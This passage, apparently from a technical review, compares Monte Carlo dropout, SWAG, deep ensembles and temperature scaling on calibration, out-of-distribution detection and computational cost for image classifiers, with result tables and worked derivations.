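| Data and network | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | SWAG |
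|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2.95 | 3.85 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 4.24 | 2.88 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.18 | 2.93 | 2.78 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 5.64 | 6.27 | 5.06 |
| SVHN, PreResNet-164 | 3.38 | 2.71 | 3.34 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PreResNet-164 | 1.63 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, WideResNet | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

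The single network, dropout and SWAG each had the highest score in three of the nine cases. Mitros and Mac Namee acknowledge that the result is not clear-cut but conclude that it favours the Bayesian methods overall. Their figures do not support that conclusion, because dropout and SWAG each beat the single network in only four cases, and the single network had the highest average score (2.87, against 2.83 for dropout and 2.69 for SWAG). A third Bayesian method, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, scored far below all the others on both datasets where they tried it.

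On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, the setting closest to the original test, dropout ranked first and the single network last. The order may have changed because the classes were different, or by chance. The study also shows that calibration can improve without detection improving. With PreResNet-164 on SVHN, SWAG cut the ECE from 0.024 to 0.009, but its separation score was no higher than the single network's.

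### Why high entropy alone is not detection

Ovadia and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images from SVHN, and temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods. A temperature above 1 also raises the entropy on images from the training classes, so this result alone does not show that temperature scaling is better at recognising unfamiliar images.

Suppose a two-class network has confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 on three familiar images, and 0.90 and 0.80 on two unfamiliar ones. A temperature of 2 lowers the first three to 0.91, 0.81 and 0.60, and the other two to 0.75 and 0.67. The mean confidence on the unfamiliar images falls from 0.85 to 0.71, but the five images stay in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.67.

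With more than two classes, temperature scaling can somewhat change the order of images ranked by confidence. Suppose a network gives one image a confidence of 0.79, with the rest divided evenly between two other classes, and another image 0.69, with nearly all the rest on one other class. A temperature of 2 lowers these confidences to 0.58 and 0.60, so the first image now ranks below the second. Such changes can improve or worsen detection, but the temperature is fitted to familiar images without regard to this effect.

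To evaluate how methods handle OOD inputs, Ovadia and colleagues compared histograms of entropy. They also mixed familiar and OOD inputs, discarded predictions below a confidence threshold, and measured accuracy on the rest. Every OOD input that remains counts as an error, so this accuracy depends on both how well a method classifies familiar inputs and how well it screens out OOD ones. They did not report AUROC for OOD inputs.

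On text, the ensemble did best by this measure. The OOD inputs were messages from the ten newsgroups left out of training and sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a general collection of English text. Most methods had their highest entropy on the general text, which differs most from the training messages. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on messages from the unknown newsgroups. Dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than the single network did, while temperature scaling hardly raised the entropy on the unknown newsgroups. Using variational inference or dropout only in the last layer produced more confident mistakes than the single network did, especially on the general text.

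The hardest test used DNA sequences from bacteria. The networks learned to classify ten classes of bacteria with about 80% accuracy, and were then tested on sequences from those classes and from 60 unknown ones. The ensemble was clearly best, followed by dropout, temperature scaling and then the single network. But even with the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. This figure depends on the share of unknown bacteria in the test data, but flagging only predictions with a confidence below 0.9 would clearly have missed many of them.

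MNIST was again an exception. When the digit classifiers received images of letters, most methods made predictions with very low entropy and high confidence. Variational inference's predictions had higher entropy, but it was also the least confident method in general.

### AUROC for SWAG and deep ensembles

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) report AUROC for both SWAG and a deep ensemble in *Laplace Redux*. Their paper is mainly about the *Laplace approximation*, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network's weights and uses the curvature of the loss to set the Gaussian's width. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over several OOD datasets. For the competing methods, they used the settings recommended in the original papers.

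| Method | Mean OOD confidence, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.921 | 0.965 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 | 0.975 |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 0.913 | 0.965 |
| Variational inference | 58.8% | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Laplace, default version | 69.0% | 0.922 | 0.962 |
| Laplace, most robust version | 55.7% | 0.924 | 0.964 |

The ensemble had the highest AUROC on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it beat the single network by 0.019, well outside the reported spread of 0.001 for the ensemble and 0.005 for the single network. SWAG's AUROC was slightly lower than the single network's, but with a spread of 0.008 the difference may be due to chance.

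SWAG's mean confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs was eight percentage points lower than the single network's, but it detected them no better. It was presumably less confident on many familiar images too. The contrast was greater for variational inference, which had a mean OOD confidence of only 58.8% and the lowest AUROC in the table. Daxberger and colleagues mark lower OOD confidence as better, but it reveals little about detection unless confidence on familiar inputs is also known.

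An alarm based on these scores would still make many mistakes, despite the seemingly high AUROC values. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the user accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, the alarm would catch about 71% of unfamiliar inputs with the ensemble, 64% with the single network and 61% with SWAG. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are unfamiliar, the ensemble would give 71 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

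Daxberger and colleagues left dropout and temperature scaling out of this test, so SWAG and dropout are easier to compare on the less reliable separation score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) studies Bayesian detectors trained on little data. The results above date from 2019 and 2021, and the ranking may differ for current pretrained networks.

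### Whether Bayesian averaging should detect unfamiliar inputs at all

The usual argument for Bayesian detectors is that the networks in a posterior agree on familiar inputs, where the data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning object that Bayesian inference does not imply such disagreement. In their simplest example, only two functions, g and h, are possible, and they differ at every input. Once the training data show that g is correct, no uncertainty remains at any input. If each observation is three times as likely under g as under h, ten observations change even odds to about 59,000 to 1. The averaged prediction then nearly equals g's, even on inputs unlike the training data.

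A neural network can represent many functions that fit the training data but differ elsewhere. Whether its posterior is uncertain far from the data depends on how much prior probability these functions have. The architecture and the prior over the weights together determine that probability.

To rule out errors from approximate inference, D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks. These behave like *Gaussian processes*, distributions over functions for which exact inference is possible in regression. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After training on n inputs $x_i$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

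$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i),$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs, the noise and $x_*$.

With the *RBF kernel*, $k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, the first term of the variance is always 1 and the second approaches 0 far from the data. For a single training input, a length scale ℓ of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at that input, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. The variance therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is.

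Ordinary networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and set negative ones to zero. Their kernel depends on the size of the inputs and the angle between them, not just on distance, so this reasoning does not apply. D'Angelo and Henning trained networks with ReLU units on points from two concentric rings, and the networks did not have high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings. Finite networks showed the same pattern when the researchers sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but comparatively accurate method.

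### Answers to the objection

One way to recognise such inputs is to choose an architecture whose kernel behaves like the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning did this on small problems with cosine units, but the RBF kernel's advantage disappeared on images. They trained Gaussian processes on pairs of MNIST digits and used the other digits or clothing images as OOD inputs. The ReLU kernel had an AUROC of 0.884 on other digits and 0.995 on clothing, compared with 0.892 and 0.979 for the RBF kernel with a length scale of 5. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, and some clothing images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were.

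The same figures show that Bayesian methods can detect such inputs well, since exact inference with an ordinary ReLU kernel detected clothing images almost perfectly. The objection shows only that Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig gave another partial answer in 2020, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Far from the data, the log-odds of a two-class ReLU network grow in proportion to the distance, so a single network's confidence approaches 1. With a Gaussian over the weights, the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds both grow in proportion to the distance. If they are μ and s times the distance, the averaged probability approaches $\Phi(\mu/s)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is 0.84 when μ equals s, but 0.999 when μ is three times s. The second value is higher than the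 confidence on many familiar inputs, so limiting extreme confidence does not guarantee detection.

Building more knowledge into the prior can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a sine wave with the RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumes a periodic function. The periodic kernel reduced the mean squared error on test data from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer rose outside the range of the training data. This confidence is justified if the wave continues, but it does not show that the inputs are unfamiliar.

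In the comparison by Daxberger and colleagues, no Bayesian method raised the AUROC more than 0.003 above the single network's, which is consistent with the objection. But they tested approximations, so the poor detection could also come from the approximation. The ensemble did better, although nothing guarantees that its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

D'Angelo and Henning also criticise the use of OOD tests to judge approximate Bayesian methods, and cite the SWAG paper as one example. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would detect a given set of inputs, a high score does not show that a method approximates that posterior well. They propose searching for inputs on which a model is certain and checking whether these resemble the training data. This search could reveal regions of unjustified certainty that standard test sets miss, because a few OOD datasets cover only a tiny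 part of what a model might encounter.

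## Comparisons at equal cost and after tuning

SWAG gives much better probabilities than a deep ensemble when a user can train only once, but the ensemble is much better when the limit is storage or the number of passes per input. Monte Carlo dropout gains little in either case once every model has a fitted temperature. The settings of SWAG and dropout can change the results enough to explain some disagreements between studies. Averaging well-calibrated networks tends to make the resulting ensemble underconfident.

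### Fitting a temperature before comparing

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that comparing methods by NLL without temperature scaling can rank them in almost any order. NLL depends on a model's overall confidence, which a single fitted temperature can correct, so one method may beat another only because its default confidence happened to suit the data. They therefore fit a temperature to every model, including the ensembles, before computing its NLL.

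They fit the temperature on one random half of the test set, compute the NLL on the other half, and then swap the halves. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results. This method doesn't require holding back any training images, but both halves come from the same source as the training data, so the results do not apply to shifted data.

Temperature scaling changed the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a single network with scaling came close to dropout and two other Bayesian methods on every architecture except VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles ranked first on VGG-16 and the WideResNet only after scaling. The scaled NLL has a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so it mainly measures overall prediction quality. It does not show which method is best calibrated before a temperature is fitted.

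### The size of the matching ensemble

Differences in NLL are hard to interpret across datasets, so Ashukha and colleagues convert them into a number of networks. If $\text{NLL}^*$ is the average NLL after temperature scaling, the *deep ensemble equivalent* of method m with k samples is

$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{NLL}^*_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \le \text{NLL}^*_m(k)\,\}.$$

A method's rating is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well. Linear interpolation between whole numbers of networks allows fractional ratings. The ensembles came from pools of 128 networks for each architecture on each CIFAR dataset.

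For example, SWAG with 100 draws has a scaled NLL of 0.826 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks has 0.840 and one of ten has 0.794, so SWAG's rating falls between five and ten, at 5.9. One SWAG run therefore achieves about the same NLL as an ensemble of six separately trained networks, but it needs 100 passes per image instead of six. With only ten draws, SWAG's NLL rises to 0.879 and its rating drops to 3.4.

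| Data and network | SWAG, 10 draws | SWAG, 100 draws | Dropout, 10 masks | Dropout, 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | 1.5 | 2.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 1.9 | 2.7 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 2.2 | 3.6 | – | – |
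| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 2.6 | 3.8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

SWAG's rating of 3.8 for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 agrees with the original SWAG paper, where one SWAG model fell between ensembles of three and five networks. Dropout's rating was at most 1.5 networks. On VGG-16, the single network was also trained with dropout, which was switched off for testing, so averaging over masks added almost nothing.

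High ratings are less precise than low ones because adding members to an already large ensemble barely changes its NLL. In one case, an ensemble of 100 independent networks received a rating of only 86.

Ashukha and colleagues did not rate SWAG or dropout on ImageNet, but they rated *fast geometric ensembling*, a related method that averages the predictions of networks collected during one training run. It was worth 2.9 to 9.5 networks on the CIFAR datasets with 100 samples, but only 1.5 on ImageNet with 50. SWAG's CIFAR ratings may therefore be a poor guide to its value on larger datasets.

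SWAG's ratings also include the benefit of SWA, which the study did not test separately. In the original SWAG paper, temperature-scaled SWA nearly matched SWAG's NLL for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, so it might achieve much of SWAG's rating of 6.0 with a single pass.

### Training time, passes and storage

The ratings for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 show how the ranking depends on the limit. SWAG's 22 stored vectors take as much space as a 22-member ensemble.

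| Held equal | Deep ensemble | SWAG | Monte Carlo dropout | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, up to 100 passes | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten passes, any number of training runs | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Storage for 22 copies of the weights, up to 100 passes | about 22 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Storage for one copy of the weights, up to 100 passes | 1.0 | – | 1.5 | 1.0 |

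The first row slightly favors dropout, because its networks trained for 400 epochs instead of 300. Maddox and colleagues recommend SWAG for situations like the one in that row, where training time is limited but predictions need not be immediate, as with large medical images.

The choice between SWAG and a deep ensemble can depend on how many predictions a user expects to make. Training on one image takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so training one network for 300 epochs on 50,000 images takes about as much as 45 million passes. An ensemble of six networks needs five more training runs than SWAG, equivalent to about 225 million passes. SWAG with 100 draws needs 94 more passes per input than the ensemble, so its total computation exceeds the ensemble's after about 2.4 million inputs. This estimate leaves out SWAG's batch-normalisation updates and assumes that its training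 run is no longer than an ordinary one.

Ashukha and colleagues found a similar trade-off for fast geometric ensembling and two other methods that collect networks during training. On CIFAR, these methods needed two to five times fewer training epochs on average to match deep ensembles, but up to 25 times as much computation at test time. Poor settings could remove the saving in training.

A user with one trained network can also use extra passes for *test-time augmentation*, which averages predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of the input. On ImageNet, 50 such copies lowered a single network's scaled NLL from 0.938 to 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks each given only the central crop. Gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where 100 copies lowered the WideResNet's NLL from 0.797 to 0.738. SWAG reached 0.614 without augmentation. Augmentation lowered dropout's NLL from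 0.751 to 0.723, so its advantage over the single network shrank from 0.046 to 0.015.

### The width of SWAG's Gaussian

A single weight θ with the loss $h\theta^2/2$ illustrates why the learning rate in the final phase of training controls the width of SWAG's Gaussian. If each gradient contains random noise of variance c, a step with learning rate η changes θ to $\theta - \eta(h\theta + \varepsilon)$. Once the weight fluctuates steadily around the minimum, its variance v no longer changes from step to step:

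$$v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2 c, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{\eta c}{h(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta c}{2h}.$$

When the learning rate η is small, the variance is proportional to η, although real networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. Ashukha and colleagues used the same learning rates as Maddox and colleagues, 0.05 for the two PreResNets on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 elsewhere. By this formula, the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large at the higher rate.

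A user can also multiply SWAG's covariance by a constant after training. Maddox and colleagues tried several constants on a WideResNet for CIFAR-100. Values below 1 gave a lower NLL, and 0.25 and the usual 0.5 were best. But they tested only one architecture and dataset, and the best constant presumably depends on the learning rate, since both affect the width of SWAG's Gaussian.

Small changes in width may not matter, but large ones can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a confidence of 0.90, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, and is right on 86% of such images. If half of SWAG's draws raise the log-odds by s and half lower them by s, the averaged confidence is:

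- 0.90 for s = 0.2, which leaves the network overconfident by 0.04;
- 0.86 for s = 1, which calibrates it;
- 0.77 for s = 2, which makes it underconfident by 0.09.

Going from s = 1 to s = 2 would take roughly four times the covariance, or four times the learning rate in the simple formula.

This could explain why SWAG was underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images in the study by Seligmann and colleagues but hardly differed from a single network on PovertyMap. The Gaussian was probably too wide on CIFAR-10 and too narrow on PovertyMap. A fitted temperature could correct the average confidence on CIFAR-10. On PovertyMap, SWAG was effectively SWA, so applying a temperature to it would give the same result as applying one to SWA, which needs no sampling.

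### Draws and batch normalisation

A single draw from SWAG's Gaussian is usually worse than an ordinary network because the random change moves the weights away from a good solution. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Ashukha and colleagues measured an error of 4.98% with one draw, 3.53% with five and 3.28% with 100, compared with 3.70% for the ordinary network.

Maddox and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 about three draws matched the NLL of SWA and about 30 gave stable accuracy. SWA, which SWAG produces anyway, is therefore the better choice for a user who can run only one or two passes. More than 30 draws may still improve NLL, since SWAG's rating for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 rose from 5.7 with 50 draws to 6.0 with 100.

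The batch-normalisation update for each draw adds computation. If each update uses 10% of the roughly 1.2 million ImageNet training images, 30 draws take about 3.6 million forward passes, which is comparable to the computation in one epoch of training. This is modest if done once, but drawing new weights for every batch of inputs would be impractical.

### The dropout rate

The dropout rate has a similar effect to the width of SWAG's Gaussian. The masks hardly change the predictions if the rate is too low, and the network loses accuracy if it is too high. When dropout removes each unit with probability p and scales up the remaining ones to compensate, the variance of the noise relative to the signal is p/(1 − p). This ratio is 0.05 at a rate of 0.05, 0.11 at 0.1 and 1 at 0.5.

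The number and position of the dropout layers matter too. Maddox et al. and Seligmann et al. applied low dropout rates throughout the network. Ashukha et al. used a rate of 0.5 for VGG-16, but only before two fully connected layers, because adding any more dropout layers made the network worse.

Dropout also takes more effort to tune than SWAG. Changing SWAG's covariance scale requires no retraining, and changing its learning rate requires repeating only the last part of training, while a new dropout rate normally requires a full run. Somebody who trains three networks to compare three dropout rates could instead train three ordinary networks and average their predictions, which would score higher than dropout did in any of the ratings above.

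### Why averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

Suppose two networks classify images into two equally common classes. Each always reports a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of the images, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Their agreement is additional evidence, but averaging their probabilities still gives a confidence of only 0.8 on these images.

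Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version of this for two classes. If Y is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, and p is the probability a network gives to the first class, they define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

This is zero for a calibrated network, while overconfidence raises it and underconfidence lowers it. For the average $\bar p$ of K networks,

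$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr].$$

The last term is zero only if all the networks make the same predictions. An ensemble of calibrated networks that disagree is therefore always underconfident by this measure, and greater disagreement makes it more underconfident. In the example above, the networks' probabilities differ by 0.6 on 32% of the images, which gives a DC of −0.058.

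Rahaman and Thiery tested this with residual networks trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

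Calibrating the members before averaging them more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. Even the ensemble of unscaled networks was probably underconfident. Its members had a mean confidence of at most about 0.81, which averaging cannot raise, and its accuracy was 78.4%. Overconfidence alone could therefore account for at most about 0.02 of its ECE of 0.059.

### Data augmentation that softens the labels

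The problem is worse when the training method already makes each network less confident. *Mixup* trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. This can correct a single network's overconfidence, but averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence further.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), Wen, Jerfel and colleagues applied mixup to deep ensembles, dropout and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup raised the accuracy of all three but worsened their ECE. Label smoothing also worsened the ECE, especially when it moved a fifth or more of the target probability away from the true class. AugMix, which combines several altered versions of an image but keeps its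 label, did not worsen the ECE. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports that using a different augmentation for each member can improve both calibration and accuracy.

Averaging samples can also worsen the calibration of SWAG and dropout networks trained with mixup. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments on CIFAR-100, averaging 20 samples instead of using individual ones raised the ECE from 0.033 to 0.055 for SWAG and from 0.049 to 0.091 for dropout. Results from networks trained with ordinary augmentation may therefore not carry over to networks trained with mixup.

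Wen and colleagues propose using mixup only for classes on which the network is overconfident. To find these classes, they compare accuracy and confidence for each class on 2,500 validation images after each epoch. On CIFAR-10, they applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The following results are for BatchEnsemble with AugMix.

| Additional training method | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, ECE | Corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE |
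|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Mixup for all classes | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Mixup for overconfident classes | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.044 |

Ordinary mixup worsened calibration on the original CIFAR-100 images but improved it on corrupted ones, where its lower confidence offset the usual overconfidence. The selective version improved calibration on both.

### Fitting one temperature to the whole ensemble

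A simpler correction is to average first and then fit one temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery apply it to the averaged probabilities $\bar p_k$:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}.$$

In the example with two networks, T = 0.5 raises the confidence from 0.80 to 0.94 where they agree and leaves it at 0.50 where they disagree, which eliminates the calibration error. The NLL is 0.50 for each network, 0.43 for their average and 0.37 after scaling. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for ensembles was always below 1, whereas overconfident single networks need a temperature above 1.

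The correction needs few labelled examples. When only 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images were available, an ensemble of 30 mixup networks had an ECE of 0.139 and an NLL of 0.961. Holding back 50 of the images to fit a temperature reduced these to 0.033 and 0.910, although accuracy fell from 70.7% to 69.9%, probably because fewer images were left for training. The corrected ECE had a standard deviation of 0.019 across different validation sets, so the size of the improvement depends on which 50 images are held back.

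One temperature cannot correct an ensemble that is underconfident on some inputs and overconfident on others. Rahaman and Thiery report that temperature scaling increased the difference in median entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images from 0.359 to 0.521. This is weak evidence of better out-of-distribution detection, because scaling can leave the ranking of images by entropy nearly unchanged.

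Whether the correction helps under dataset shift depends on how underconfident the ensemble was. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, scaling the ensemble of mixup networks lowered its ECE from 0.151 to 0.017 and its NLL from 1.145 to 1.059. The noise reduced accuracy by only about six points, so the ensemble was still far too underconfident without scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibrating the members before combining them worked better under natural shifts, where some remaining underconfidence was useful. Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to their selective mixup improved calibration on the original test images but not on shifted ones.

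## Why independently trained networks hold up better

The leading explanation is that networks trained from different random starts reach different basins and make different errors. SWAG draws and dropout masks give variations on one solution that tend to share its errors. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still explains the success of deep ensembles this way. Experiments confirm that independently trained networks disagree more than variations on one solution do, and that more disagreement gives a better ensemble when the members are equally accurate. It is less clear that the members must come from different basins, and forcing large networks to disagree usually makes the ensemble worse.

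Suppose five networks classify a badly blurred photograph into ten classes, and each gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9. If they all favor the same class, their average still gives it 0.9. If each favors a different one and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine classes, the highest probability in the average is only 0.19. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence only to the extent that the networks disagree.

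### What averaging guarantees

Let $p_m$ be the probability that network m gives to the true class of some input, and $\bar p$ the average over M networks. The negative logarithm is convex, so its curve lies above the tangent at $\bar p$:

$$-\log p_m \ge -\log \bar p - \frac{p_m - \bar p}{\bar p}.$$

Averaging both sides over the networks removes the last term, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. This leaves a case of Jensen's inequality:

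$$-\log \bar p \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_m.$$

The same holds after averaging over all test inputs, so the NLL of the averaged probabilities is never above the members' average NLL. The difference between the two is the *Jensen gap*, which is zero when all the networks give the true class the same probability.

If two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average NLL is 1.204, while the NLL of their averaged prediction is 0.693. If they give it 0.55 and 0.45, averaging lowers the NLL only from 0.698 to 0.693. For small differences, the gap is roughly the variance of the networks' probabilities $p_m$ divided by $2\bar p^2$, where $\bar p$ is their mean.

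Both pairs' averaged predictions have the same NLL because the members of the pair that disagrees more have a worse average NLL. A fair test of disagreement compares pairs whose members have the same average NLL. Two networks that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.275 have the same average NLL as the pair at 0.55 and 0.45, but their averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.53 instead of 0.69.

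Jensen's inequality applies equally to SWAG draws and dropout masks, so it cannot explain by itself why ensembles do better. It also doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will beat its best member. In the example, the network that gave the true class a probability of 0.9 had an NLL of 0.105 on its own, lower than the ensemble's. The inequality doesn't apply to accuracy or ECE, and averaging well-calibrated networks can raise the ECE.

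The Brier score has a similar guarantee. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that averaging the members' predictions improves on their average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. If two members give the same class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in a two-class problem, their average Brier score is 0.82, the averaged prediction scores 0.50, and the variance is 0.32.

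### Disagreement within and between basins

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how far networks disagree. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine similarity of the weights and the share of test images that received different labels:

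$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_n;\theta_1)\neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\bigr].$$

Networks saved at different times in one training run had similar weights and predictions. Networks from different random starts had weight vectors almost at right angles, and their predictions differed much more. Fort and colleagues varied the random start and the order of the training data separately. Both made the networks' predictions differ, but the random start contributed more.

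A curved path of low loss connects the basins of two independently trained networks, although the loss is high on the straight line between them. Along this path, accuracy stays about the same while the predicted labels change. Networks joined by such a path can therefore be about equally accurate but make different errors.

Inaccurate networks disagree more simply because they make more mistakes. If two networks with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ make their errors independently on C classes, the expected disagreement is

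$$d = a_1(1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_1) + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

If two ten-class networks make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, they will disagree on about 19% of inputs when both are 90% accurate and 58% when both are 64% accurate. Because less accurate networks disagree more by chance, Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate and plotted the result against its accuracy. Even independently trained networks disagreed less than they would if their errors were independent, so their errors still overlap.

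They then sampled networks around a single trained solution in four ways:

- by moving the weights different distances in random directions;
- by applying dropout at randomly chosen rates;
- by drawing each weight from its own normal distribution, fitted to recent training steps, which is close to the diagonal version of SWAG;
- by drawing from a low-rank Gaussian along the main directions in which the weights had recently moved, which is close to SWAG's low-rank part.

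All four sampling methods gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than independent training did. Samples that differed more from the original network were less accurate, whereas a new training run produced a different network with about the same accuracy. This gap was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

These Gaussians were probably narrower than SWAG's, because Fort and colleagues' usual schedule for the two smaller networks halved the learning rate every ten epochs, while SWAG keeps it fairly high. A wider Gaussian would have produced more disagreement, but it might also have reduced accuracy more.

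On clean CIFAR-10 images, ensembling brought larger gains than sampling around one solution, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Fort and colleagues found the same for accuracy and Brier score on corrupted images. They also drew five networks with each method and measured the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* of their predictions, which is the disagreement term in the entropy formula used for OOD detection. The divergence was highest for independently trained networks, and the gap between them and the other methods grew as the corruption became stronger.

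For out-of-distribution images from SVHN, the divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for networks saved during one run, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal one. The paper's text describes the divergence as an average over the five networks, but the printed formula is a sum. This affects only the scale, not the order.

Fort and colleagues did not report ECE. Zamyatin and colleagues connect those results to ECE in their 2026 replication on CIFAR-10, which includes BatchEnsemble. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and each member multiplies $W$ entry by entry with its own rank-one matrix $r_i s_i^\top$.

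| Method | Divergence, original images | Divergence, strongest corruption | ECE, strongest corruption | Divergence, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 0.323 | – | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.308 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

Under corruption, methods whose predictions diverge more have lower ECE. This holds even between dropout and the ensemble, which were about equally accurate. The pattern does not extend to OOD detection. On SVHN, dropout's predictions disagreed with each other about twelve times as much as BatchEnsemble's did, but its AUROC was no higher.

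Disagreement among members may not account for all of the ensemble's lower confidence. If Zamyatin and colleagues used the usual definition of the divergence, subtracting it from the total entropy gives the members' average entropy. Under corruption, this average would be 0.417, compared with 0.327 for the single network. The members would then already be somewhat less confident than the single network, although they should have had the same kind of training.

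### The argument for covering several basins

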